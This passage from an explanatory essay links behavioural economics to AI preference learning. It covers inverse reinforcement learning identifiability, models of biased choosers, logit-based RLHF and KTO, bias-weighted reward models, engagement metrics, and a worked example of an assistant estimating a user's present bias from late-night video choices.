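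Bernheim and Taubinsky also take seriously the possibility that people construct their preferences when they have to choose. They favor Bernheim and Rangel's framework partly because it does not require people to have coherent true preferences. It excludes choices based on misunderstandings and allows the remaining choices to conflict. They also argue that people's choices deserve respect even if no true preferences lie behind them, because people's lives are their own and nobody else can directly observe their experience. They add that a person choosing for themselves has the same aim as a policymaker who wants to benefit them, whereas someone rating their happiness in a survey is only answering a question.

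These points can also answer the objection about the inner agent, but they defend Bernheim and Rangel's framework better than they defend the long-run criterion, which does need a reason to prefer Sunday's choice. Infante and colleagues object that the framework is "rather unhelpful" when choices conflict, because it leaves the options unranked. In a later response to critics of his book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden says that most work of this kind implicitly relies on an inner rational agent. He argues that economists should prioritize people's opportunities over their welfare.

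Economists can judge some policies even when the ranking is ambiguous. If a gym opens nearby and reduces the discomfort of exercising from $10 to $8, the person will choose to exercise whether the choice is made on Sunday or Monday. Under the original conditions, a program that costs $6 per extra session is not worthwhile by either day's standard, because the session is worth at most $5. If the program costs $3, whether it is worthwhile depends on which day's choice the economist uses.

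## Why AI systems that infer values face the same identification problem

Someone books an exercise class on Sunday and skips it on Monday. An AI assistant that manages this person's calendar needs to judge which choice was the mistake to decide whether to keep suggesting classes. Economists and AI researchers both have trouble settling that question from choices.

AI researchers usually describe what someone wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and a system learns by trial and error to earn a high total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the system observes behavior and infers the reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate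 (2024) relate IRL to the economists' method of revealed preference. They also distinguish between using IRL to imitate behavior and using it to learn what a person wants. Any reward function that produces good driving is enough to copy a skilled driver, but learning what a person wants requires inferring a reward function close to the true one.

The parts of the problem correspond closely to those in economics:

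| Economics | AI research | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Reward | How unpleasant exercise is and how much good it does |
| Bias model | Planner, or behavioral model | Present bias with a β of 0.6 |
| Choice probabilities | Policy | Booking on Sunday, skipping on Monday |

### Four explanations of a skipped class

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a hypothetical system that knows exactly what a person would do in every situation (the person's policy). The system doesn't know how rational the person is, so it looks for a planner and a reward that together produce this policy.

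In the example, at least four such pairs fit. Not booking a class and not attending one are both worth zero.

| Reward | Planner | Best action on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise costs 10 now and brings 15 later | Present-biased, with a β of 0.6 | Attend, if β is set to 1 |
| Booking is worth 3, attending −1 | Rational: picks the highest reward | Skip |
| Booking is worth −3, attending 1 | Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | Attend |
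| Whatever the person does is worth 1, anything else 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward | Skip |

The first pair describes the person from the previous section, who values the class at 3 on Sunday and −1 on Monday. The second describes someone who likes having a class scheduled but dislikes exercise. The third describes someone who has the opposite preferences and always chooses the option they like least. The fourth describes someone who wants to do whatever they do.

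Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone cannot rule out any reward, because every reward can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. They also applied an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, its loss under some reward is at least half the largest loss that any behavior could incur under any reward.

Observing the person in more environments does not solve the problem, because in each one an anti-rational person makes the same choices as a rational person with the opposite reward.

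### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair, consisting of a reward function and a planner that turns it into behavior, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.

Running the planner on the reward in any fitting pair produces the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a program that contains the policy needs only a few more lines to produce the fourth pair in the table, whose reward gives one point to each action in the policy and whose planner chooses the action with the most points. The fourth pair is therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be, although the system learns nothing from it about what the person wants.

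Preferring simpler explanations also fails to separate a reward from its opposite. Reversing a reward-planner pair adds only two minus signs to the program, one in front of the reward and one inside the planner. In the reversed version of the present-biased pair, exercise brings a person 10 in pleasure now and 15 in harm later, and the person picks whatever they value least. On Sunday the class is worth −3 to them, so they book it. On Monday it is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1, so they skip it.

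The extra minus signs in the reversed pair aren't a reliable reason to reject it. Under a common version of Occam's razor, each additional bit of program makes an explanation half as likely, so ten extra bits would make it about 1,000 times less likely. But "choose the highest" and "choose the lowest" are about equally short instructions in most programming languages, so which pair is shorter depends largely on arbitrary features of the language.

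Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair most people would consider correct is more complex than the trivial ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. In support, they note that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple rule. Even if the conjecture is false, the system has no good reason to reject the reversed pair.

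People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observing behavior, and argue that an AI system needs some too. The economists' long-run criterion, which treats impatience in the moment as an error, is an example. Later researchers have also looked for additional data, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using tasks for which the person's reward is already known.

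### How the economists' theorem differs

Economists exclude most of these pairs before they look at any data, by assuming how people choose. Their theorem about choices over time assumes that people are sophisticated and choose according to a logit model, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner. Even under the economists' assumptions, many combinations of β, δ and utilities fit the same choices.

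Economists who use the logit model assume that choice precision (b) is positive, which means that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. Choice frequencies can't show that this is true. If someone chooses A over B 73% of the time, the product of b and A's advantage over B is 1. A precision of 1 and an advantage of 1 would fit, but so would a precision of −1 and an advantage of −1, which would describe someone who usually picks the worse option.

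The two results also differ in how much additional data can help. Economists who know the form of the planner can narrow the remaining possibilities by using an exclusion restriction or observing people in a second environment. Neither method is enough if the planner could take any form.

Even when the planner is completely known, choices don't determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to Magnac and Thesmar, and to later work in machine learning. The earlier example about exercising in May and hiking in June has three situations (May, June when fit, and June when unfit) with two options each, so there are six rewards to infer from only three choice frequencies. Economists set the reward for staying at home to zero in all three situations, which leaves three unknowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026)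 gives the same count for the general case.

Without this convention, a researcher can always fit the data by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows. If 27% of people exercise in May, exercise gets a reward of log 0.27 = −1.31 and staying at home gets log 0.73 = −0.31. The difference is −1, for which the logit formula predicts that 27% exercise. These rewards make every situation equally good to reach, so the future has no effect on the choice. This is a noisy version of the fourth pair, in which the person wants to do what they do.

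These rewards predict different behavior when the environment changes. Suppose that exercising in May no longer makes people fit by June. The original data fitted both an exercise utility of −2.8 with a βδ of 0.9 and a utility of −2 with a βδ of 0.5. Without the fitness benefit, the first combination predicts that 6% of people will exercise, the second predicts 12%, and the logarithmic reward still predicts 27%. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggests that researchers who can run experiments may be able to tell such rewards apart by changing people's environments and observing how they respond.

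### Which ambiguities matter

A system doesn't need to find the exact reward if all the rewards that fit the observed behavior lead to the same decisions. Skalse and Abate worked out when this is true for three common planners. The first always takes the best action. The second, which AI researchers call Boltzmann-rational, applies the logit formula to the long-run value of each action. The third, maximal causal entropy, balances earning reward against keeping behavior random.

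For the two noisy planners, all the rewards that fit the person's behavior rank every possible policy in the same order, as long as the system uses the correct planner, environment and discount factor. The system can then safely use any of those rewards. If the person always takes the best action, the system can still find the best policy but generally can't rank the others, because the data don't show how often the person would choose one inferior action over another.

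Suppose someone with a discount factor δ of 0.9 per step can go straight home or stop at a library on the way. Adding 90 to the reward for entering the library and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it doesn't change their behavior. At the start, they count the later loss as 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the two changes cancel. Once inside, they have to leave anyway. AI researchers call such a change potential shaping. Behavior is no longer guaranteed to stay the same if the system later uses the reward with a different discount factor.

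If the system uses the altered reward with a δ of 0.91, the changes no longer cancel, and stopping at the library is worth 1 less than before (90 − 91 = −1). If the amounts are 9,000 and 10,000, it is worth 100 less, which could easily outweigh the person's real reasons for going. However close the two discount factors are, large enough amounts can reverse the system's recommendation.

A similar problem arises if the system is wrong about what an action will lead to. Suppose a train is on time half the time, and a passenger's reward is 2 if it is on time and 0 if it is late, for an average of 1. Another passenger, whose reward is −100 if the train is on time and 102 if it is late, also averages 1 and so takes the train equally often. If the train is instead on time 60% of the time, the first passenger's average rises to 1.2 and the second's falls to −19.2.

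In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measured how far an inferred reward can be from the true one. Their scale runs from 0, for rewards that rank all policies in the same order, to 1, for rewards that rank them in reverse. Two unrelated rewards are usually about 0.5 apart. They proved that a system that assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor cannot guarantee an error below 0.5 in any environment where actions make a difference. The same is true if its model of the environment is slightly wrong.

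Assuming the wrong value for choice precision is harmless by this measure, because it multiplies every reward by the same positive number and so leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

Small errors in the observed choices can also lead a system to infer the opposite of someone's true preference. With a choice precision of 1, someone who prefers A by 0.004 chooses it 50.1% of the time, and someone who prefers B by the same amount chooses A 49.9% of the time. Excluding very small rewards does not solve this, because large amounts within a reward can cancel out and leave only a tiny preference between actions.

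These are worst-case results. Hardly anyone assigns a reward of 9,000 to entering a library and −10,000 to leaving it, and a system that considers only plausible rewards might avoid the largest errors. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this, but point out that the true reward must then be among those the system considers. Although their results don't show how large the error would be for a typical person, they show that a nearly correct model of the person doesn't guarantee a nearly correct reward, and economists' estimates of how people discount the future often differ widely.

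### People whose plans change

The three standard planners assume steady discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) extends the analysis to people who discount in other ways. In its example, a person weights a payoff t steps away by 1/(1 + t). Joining a gym has a payoff of -1, exercising at the next step has a payoff of -16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. Going home is worth 0.

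At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person wants to do it. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person joins and then goes home, while a sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate also consider a resolute person, who keeps to the original plan and exercises.

Even if the system knows exactly how the person discounts and whether they are naive or sophisticated, several sets of rewards still fit the person's choices. For example, subtracting 40 from the reward for both options the person has after joining leaves the choice between them unchanged. At the start, that loss is one step away and has a weight of one half, so adding 20 to the reward for joining offsets it.

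| Action | Original reward | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Join | −1 | 19 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Go home after joining | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefits of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |

A naive person behaves the same way under both rewards, and so does a sophisticated one. Suppose the system is meant to help the person act consistently, and plans for them with a constant δ of 0.9. Under the original reward, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 30 = 8.9, so the system recommends it. Under the altered reward, the same plan is worth 19 − 0.9 × 56 + 0.81 × 30 = −7.1, so the system recommends going straight home.

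Skalse and Abate proved that this can happen for any true reward in almost any environment, unless the person's discount factor for the first step equals the one the system plans with. In the gym example, these factors are 0.5 and 0.9. With β–δ preferences, they are βδ and δ, so the problem arises whenever β is not 1. An economist who estimates β and then sets it to 1 to judge what is best for the person therefore needs more than the person's choices in one environment.

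The economists' convention would rule out the altered reward, because it sets the value of going home at zero both before and after joining, while the altered reward sets it at −40 after joining. But someone who has just paid for a membership may well feel worse about going home than someone who has not. The system's recommendation then depends partly on an assumption about guilt that can't be tested from the person's choices.

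### Users who misread their results

A person can also plan sensibly but misperceive what happens to them. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked whether an AI system can detect this from a user's choices. In their model, the user repeatedly picks one of several options, each of which succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability. The user learns from experience and, before each choice, draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs, then picks the option with the highest draw. The system sees which options the user picks but not whether those options succeed.

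Suppose the user recognizes every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. An option that succeeds 80% of the time then appears to succeed 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 90% of the time. One that succeeds 40% of the time appears to succeed 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of the time.

This user's choices follow the same probabilities as those of an unbiased user who starts with the same beliefs and whose options really do succeed 90% and 70% of the time. The two users are equally likely to pick a given option first, and equally likely to see it succeed. Their beliefs after the first result therefore follow the same probabilities, and so do their second choices and all later ones. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method can distinguish the two users from their choices alone, however long it observes them. In simulations with 10,000 users of each type, several classification methods were right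 about 50% of the time. A system that also saw the real results could tell the users apart.

This bias shrinks the difference between the options' apparent success rates from 40 percentage points to 20, but the better option still looks better. Other misperceptions can reverse the order. If a user sees 30% of successes and 80% of failures as successes, the better option appears to succeed 40% of the time and the worse one 60%. The user will come to favor the worse option, and the system will have no way to detect the mistake.

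### What an active test can expose

Biechy and colleagues then tested for confirmation bias by letting the system interfere and make an option fail. The more confident biased users are in an option, the more likely they are to see its failure as a success, so they can get stuck with a poor option. In a simulation with four options and 1,000 choices, the shortfall from always picking the best option was 17 times as large for biased users as for unbiased ones.

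Suppose the user's beliefs about an option are equivalent to having seen 5 successes and 1 failure, so they expect it to succeed 83% of the time. The system now makes it fail 16 times in a row. An unbiased user now has the equivalent of 5 successes and 17 failures, expects a success rate of 23%, and will probably switch. A user with strong confirmation bias may see all 16 failures as successes, expect a success rate of 95%, and stay.

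The proof that the test works assumes that the user is already confident in the option and becomes very unlikely to notice failures as that confidence grows. The test cannot detect some other biases. Suppose a user recognizes every failure but mistakes half of all successes for failures. Options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time appear to this user to succeed 40% and 20% of the time. The user behaves like an unbiased user whose options really succeed 40% and 20% of the time. Forcing failures does not reveal the difference, because both users recognize every forced failure.

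The user who sees half of all failures as successes is an intermediate case and would see about 8 of the 16 forced failures as successes. An unbiased user would see none, so the test provides some information. But Biechy and colleagues did not work out how many failures the system would need. They also leave open whether a system could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

In simulations, the test could reliably separate biased from unbiased users after 16 rounds if the system forced users to keep picking the same option, but an unbiased user suffered about 16 failures. When users could switch, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users averaged only 9.6 failures because most gave up on the option. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker and requires 260 rounds. A language model given the records of such tests ranked a biased user above an unbiased one up to 92% of the time, but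 it was less accurate at deciding whether a particular user was biased.

Biechy and colleagues consider even 16 forced failures far too disruptive for real use, because people would get frustrated or leave. They have not tried the test on people, who might persist for good reasons. For example, a user who has relied on a tool for years could reasonably assume that a run of failures is a temporary fault, but the test would classify that user as biased.

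They also argue that designers should never fabricate results, and should test only users who have consented, keep the stakes low, and use evidence that those users can check. Researchers can intervene without deception, as Allcott and Taubinsky did when they gave light-bulb buyers true information.

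## Building bias models into AI preference learning

To infer what someone wants from their behavior, an AI system must assume something about how that person chooses. Most systems use the logit model, which AI researchers call noisy rationality. Since the 2010s, researchers have tried to replace it with models of biased choosers. Some built a particular bias into the system, and others tried to have the system learn the bias from data.

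### Assuming a particular bias

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models a person who walks through a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. The person may discount hyperbolically, may be naive or sophisticated about it, and may be wrong about which restaurants are open. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so a donut shop can be tempting at first and unpleasant afterwards.

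Suppose the person gives a payoff d steps away a weight of 1/(1 + d). Donuts bring 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while a vegetarian cafe brings 2 on arrival and 6 a step later. When the donut shop is three steps away and the cafe five, donuts are worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.9 and the cafe is worth 2/6 + 6/7 = 1.2, so the person sets out for the cafe. The route passes the donut shop, and at its door donuts are worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the cafe 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.2, so a naive person goes in. A sophisticated person foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

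The system uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise from the walk. It starts by treating all combinations of these within set limits as equally likely, then gives more weight to those that make the observed walk more probable. If someone heads for the cafe but ends up in the donut shop, either they choose very erratically or they are naive and like the cafe somewhat better. A naive person who liked the cafe much better would have walked past the donuts.

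In one test, the researchers gave the system data on a person who ate at a donut shop twice and reached the cafe once, by the long route. The system assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the cafe. A version without time inconsistency favored donuts and could account for the detour only as noise. The 59% figure rose when the researchers assumed that very erratic choices were less likely, so the result depended partly on how much noise they assumed in the person's choices.

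Evans and colleagues had no true preference to compare the system's inference with, so they asked 50 people to judge the same walks. Of the 50, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, which does not rule out an even split. Even close agreement would show only that the system interprets behavior as onlookers do, and onlookers can be wrong about what a person prefers.

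Later researchers have modeled other departures from rationality. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds attention to the model of how people plan, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets foresight vary with the situation. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a person who is still learning to act well, whose early choices are a poor guide to what they want. They prove that some methods can recover the person's preferences under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

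### Learning the bias from data

If researchers don't know which bias a person has, they could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to act as the planner. They had to assume, because of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the system is given the person's rewards in some of those tasks or that the person plans nearly optimally.

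The researchers tested the method on simulated people in random mazes, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The six kinds of simulated people included optimal planners, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, and people who underestimated the chance of slipping off course. Each kind had a precise and a noisy version. To score a method, the researchers computed the best plan for the rewards it had inferred, then measured how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

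| Method | Average of all 12 | Optimal, precise | Naive, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 67.0% | 87.3% | 52.8% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 77.3% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 98.5% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal planning | 86.4% | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| Learned planner, no such starting point | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
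| Exact planning formula, assumes near-optimal planning | 71.9% | 98.1% | 47.7% |

Both successful ways of learning the planner beat the networks with a fixed assumption on average. Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was small compared with the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. But they based this on the optimal planner, for whom the exact formula earned 98.1%. The formula's advantage depends on people being almost as precise as it assumes. With most of the noisy people, the formula did much worse, and averaged over all twelve it did worse than the learned planners.

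The network that started with no model of planning predicted behavior best, but the rewards it inferred were the least accurate and almost useless. When the researchers moved the walls of the maze, it predicted 72% of the optimal planner's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started from optimal planning. Accurate predictions are therefore weak evidence that a system has correctly inferred what someone wants.

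*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) learns decision rules from people's choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Its model predicts these choices at least as well as earlier models. It first learns how a person simplifies each fact about the patients, then combines the simplified facts into a choice. For example, some people care whether a patient has any dependents but ignore how many. Ignoring the number could be a shortcut that saves effort, or it could reflect the person's considered view of what is fair. The same choices fit both explanations, so learning the rule isn't enough to determine whether an AI system should correct it.

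### What a wrong bias model costs

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much less accurately a system infers a person's rewards when it assumes the wrong bias. They used simulated people because researchers can't directly observe a real person's true rewards. They started from the standard equation for optimal planning and changed one part at a time, such as how the person discounts future rewards, judges probabilities or weighs losses.

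If a person is systematically biased, a system that assumes noisy rationality could do worse than one that learns nothing from the person. Suppose four possible reward functions start out equally likely. A system that learns nothing gives the true one a 25% chance, but a system with the wrong bias model may become confident in a false one and give the true one 1%. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a person who looks only a few steps ahead walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A system that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

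The system often did much better if it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong. This is encouraging, because economists' estimates of β vary widely. But each simulated person had only one bias. With real people, even the kind of bias can be hard to identify, since a shortage of cash or a complicated question can lead to choices that look like present bias.

A bias can make someone's choices reveal more about what they want, if the system models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they valued speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they valued speed enough. With four possible rewards, the system typically gave the true one a probability of about 50% for the short-sighted driver but only 25% for the far-sighted one, which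 is no better than guessing.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in the bias model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They proved that it can when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does. Their proof constructs a hypothetical person who follows the assumed model except at the actions the system has recorded. Real people are unlikely to differ from a model in such a contrived way.

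Hong and colleagues then proved a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × mismatch between the true and assumed choice probabilities

The constant c measures how sharply choices depend on the reward. With c fixed, halving the mismatch halves the upper limit on the squared error. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make them more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that violate this condition.

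The researchers also collected data from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which players try to land on a pad. The system had to infer the pad's position, which the researchers knew. Players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers blended a model of near-perfect play with a model trained to imitate the players. The closer the blend was to the players' real behavior, the more accurately the system located the pad.

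This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that a slightly wrong discount factor can allow large errors. But those errors arise when different rewards fit the person's choices equally well, whereas Hong and colleagues assume that the data are enough to identify one reward. Their blended models also move directly towards the players' true behavior, while a researcher who corrects for present bias but overlooks inattention may not get closer to how people actually behave.

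### The logit model in language-model training

AI companies train language models partly on people's judgments of the models' answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns a score for each answer. The reward model uses the logit model, which AI researchers usually call the Bradley–Terry model, with scores in place of utilities. They normally fix choice precision b at one value for every comparison. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If b is 1 and 75% of people prefer a flattering answer to an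 accurate one, the flattering answer scores log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1 points more, whether people value flattery or were misled by it.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the logit model with a formula based on prospect theory. Its method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each answer. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the model's current probability of writing it and the probability when training began, so doubling the probability gives a reward of 0.69. The reference point is the model's average drift from its starting version. An answer's value follows an S-shaped curve around that point, and researchers can weight good and bad answers differently to represent loss aversion.

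In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on school math problems when trained with KTO and 40.0% when trained with direct preference optimization, a popular method that learns from comparisons. Data for KTO was also easier to collect, since people give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down more often than they compare two answers.

Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the weights in KTO to make a more capable model, not to estimate how loss-averse people are. By default, they give good and bad answers the same weight. When they gave bad answers twice the weight, close to the traditional λ of about 2, the math score fell to 47.0% and the score on a set of difficult reasoning problems fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. They recommend giving good answers at least as much total weight as bad ones, although they expect the opposite to work better for tasks such as avoiding toxic language.

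Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that comparisons cannot identify prospect-theory values. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0, or of 5 and 4. A logit model with a precision of 1 predicts that people prefer the better answer 73% of the time in both cases, because it uses only the difference between the rewards. But if the reference point is 2, both answers are losses in the first case and gains in the second. We can't tell from the comparisons whether the person was choosing between two gains or two losses.

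### Giving suspect judgments less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep the logit model but let choice precision vary from one comparison to the next. A separate language model, the judge, estimates the probability D that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The precision for that comparison is then

b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

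The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses weight, and k sets how abruptly the weight falls. When θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a precision of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02.

Suppose three people choose a biased answer and one person chooses the correct one. With a fixed precision of 1, the reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 points higher. If the judge gives the three biased choices a precision of 0.02 and the correct choice 0.98, the correct answer scores about 3.6 points higher instead.

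Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases. In one well-known example, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which can't be true because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The larger of their two data sets has about 29,000 test cases. The researchers simulated the human labels by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four.

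A model trained on these labels with varying precision answered correctly 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Training with a fixed precision lowered accuracy to about 2%. The benefit of varying the precision depended heavily on how often the judge recognized the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, varying the precision improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points relative to a fixed precision. For the four that it recognized less than 55% of the time, the improvement was at most 1 point.

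All these questions had known right answers. Besides using the answers for scoring, the researchers used some of them to choose θ and k, and to reverse the judge's ratings for kinds of bias that it tended to get backward. Present bias and loss aversion have no known right answers to use this way. If an annotator prefers travel advice that avoids any chance of losing a deposit, the judge may label this as loss aversion and give the preference almost no weight, even if losing the deposit would upset the annotator.

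Researchers can't separate precision from strength of preference using choices alone, so the judge's opinion, rather than the person's behavior, determines which preferences count. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but reply that they discount people's choices only where decades of psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. This is a good defense for errors in judging probability, but economists still disagree about whether impatience and loss aversion are errors.

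### Learning from what people watch

Online platforms often measure what users want by engagement, such as how long they watch or how often they click. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this can mislead even a platform that aims only to make its users happy. In the paper's model, a deliberate side of the user decides whether to visit and when to leave, but an impulsive side can keep the user watching.

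After each video, the deliberate side wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user leaves only when the impulsive side lets go, and each video has a probability p of drawing the user into the next one. If a wanted video is worth v and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere, then on average

videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

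Suppose v is 2 and W is 1. Two changes to the videos could have the same effect on engagement:

| Videos on offer | Number watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Original (q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 8/9, p = 0) | 9 | 9 |
| Harder to stop watching (q = 0.8, p = 0.8) | 9 | 1 |

A platform that sees only the rise from 5 to 9 cannot tell whether users are better or worse off. If the platform keeps raising p, engagement will rise steadily until p exceeds 5/6, at which point the net benefit becomes negative and the user stops visiting.

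Such a gap can also arise without impulse if a platform increases viewing by offering a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much they had wanted to watch. Users in the second row of the table would say 9 videos, and those in the third row would say 5. The platform shouldn't simply minimize unwanted viewing, since people who never visit have none. The model also treats the deliberate side's preferences as the user's true preferences, much as the economists' long-run criterion does.

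Researchers have begun to compare engagement with what people say they value. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested rankings with 141 participants, who saw two versions of their own Twitter feed side by side, one in Twitter's engagement order and one reordered to favor a particular value. They had to pick the version that reflected that value. The experiment tested whether people can recognize a value in a feed, but not whether they are better off reading it. Both versions used posts from the engagement feed, so reordering could not bring in posts that Twitter had left out.

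*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) surveyed young American adults and had them design news feeds for imaginary people with particular values. It concludes that ranking news by stated preferences could usefully complement ranking it by engagement. But people may choose differently for an imaginary reader than for themselves at the end of a long day. The phone-use experiment gives more direct evidence of a conflict, because its participants set limits on their own apps and then used those apps less.

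### Does a user value late-night video?

An AI assistant might use economists' methods to learn more about a user than it could from viewing time alone. The following example is an inference from the economics, not a tested procedure.

Suppose a user often watches an hour of video after midnight before a workday, and the assistant has to decide whether to keep suggesting videos. Let u be the enjoyment and h the next day's tiredness, both in dollars, and let δ = 1. The user watches whenever u > β × h. A user with u = 6, h = 5 and β = 1 watches and gains $1. Another user with u = 6, h = 8 and β = 0.7 also watches, because 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, but loses $2 when judged in advance. The assistant can't distinguish these two users using viewing records alone.

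The assistant can vary timing and price. On some days it asks at noon how much money, paid next month, the user would need in return for skipping that night's video. On others it asks at midnight. It carries out some of the answers so that the user has a reason to take the question seriously. At noon everything lies in the future, so β cancels and the answer is u − h. At midnight β lowers the value of both the tiredness and the money but not the enjoyment, so the answer is u/β − h. If the user can sleep late before a free day, h is zero on those nights. The present-biased user would then answer:

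| Time of question | Before a workday | Before a free day |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | −$2.00 | $6.00 |
| Midnight | $0.57 | $8.57 |

The −$2 means that at noon the user would pay $2 to have the video blocked. The answers before a free day give a β of 6/8.57, or 0.7, provided staying up on those nights does no harm later. To calculate h, the assistant must also assume that video is equally enjoyable on both kinds of night.

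The assistant should choose the nights at random, including nights when the user goes to bed early. A user without present bias might value video at $1 on 80% of worknights and −$14 on the other 20%, perhaps because an early meeting comes up during the day. At noon, when the user doesn't yet know which kind of night it will be, video is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 14 = −$2. If the assistant asks only when the user is watching, the answer will always be $1, and the assistant will mistake the difference between −$2 and $1 for present bias.

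The assistant can also ask the user at noon how long they expect to watch that evening. If they repeatedly predict 20 minutes and watch 60, they may be naive about their present bias, or they may keep underestimating how stressful their evenings will be. Either way, they are unlikely to set a limit unprompted, and showing them their past viewing could help. If they correctly predict 60 minutes, telling them more about their habits will probably change little.

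Using a β estimated from the user's spending or work would be risky, because experiments disagree about how closely a person's present bias in one domain matches that in another. The assistant should estimate β from the user's decisions about late-night video, or at least treat an estimate from another domain as very uncertain.

If the assistant has only the midnight answers, it can still show how its conclusion depends on β. The $8 difference between the two midnight answers measures the tiredness for any value of β, because the tiredness and the payment both come later. The enjoyment is worth β × $8.57.

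| Assumed β | Enjoyment | Tiredness | Net value before a workday |
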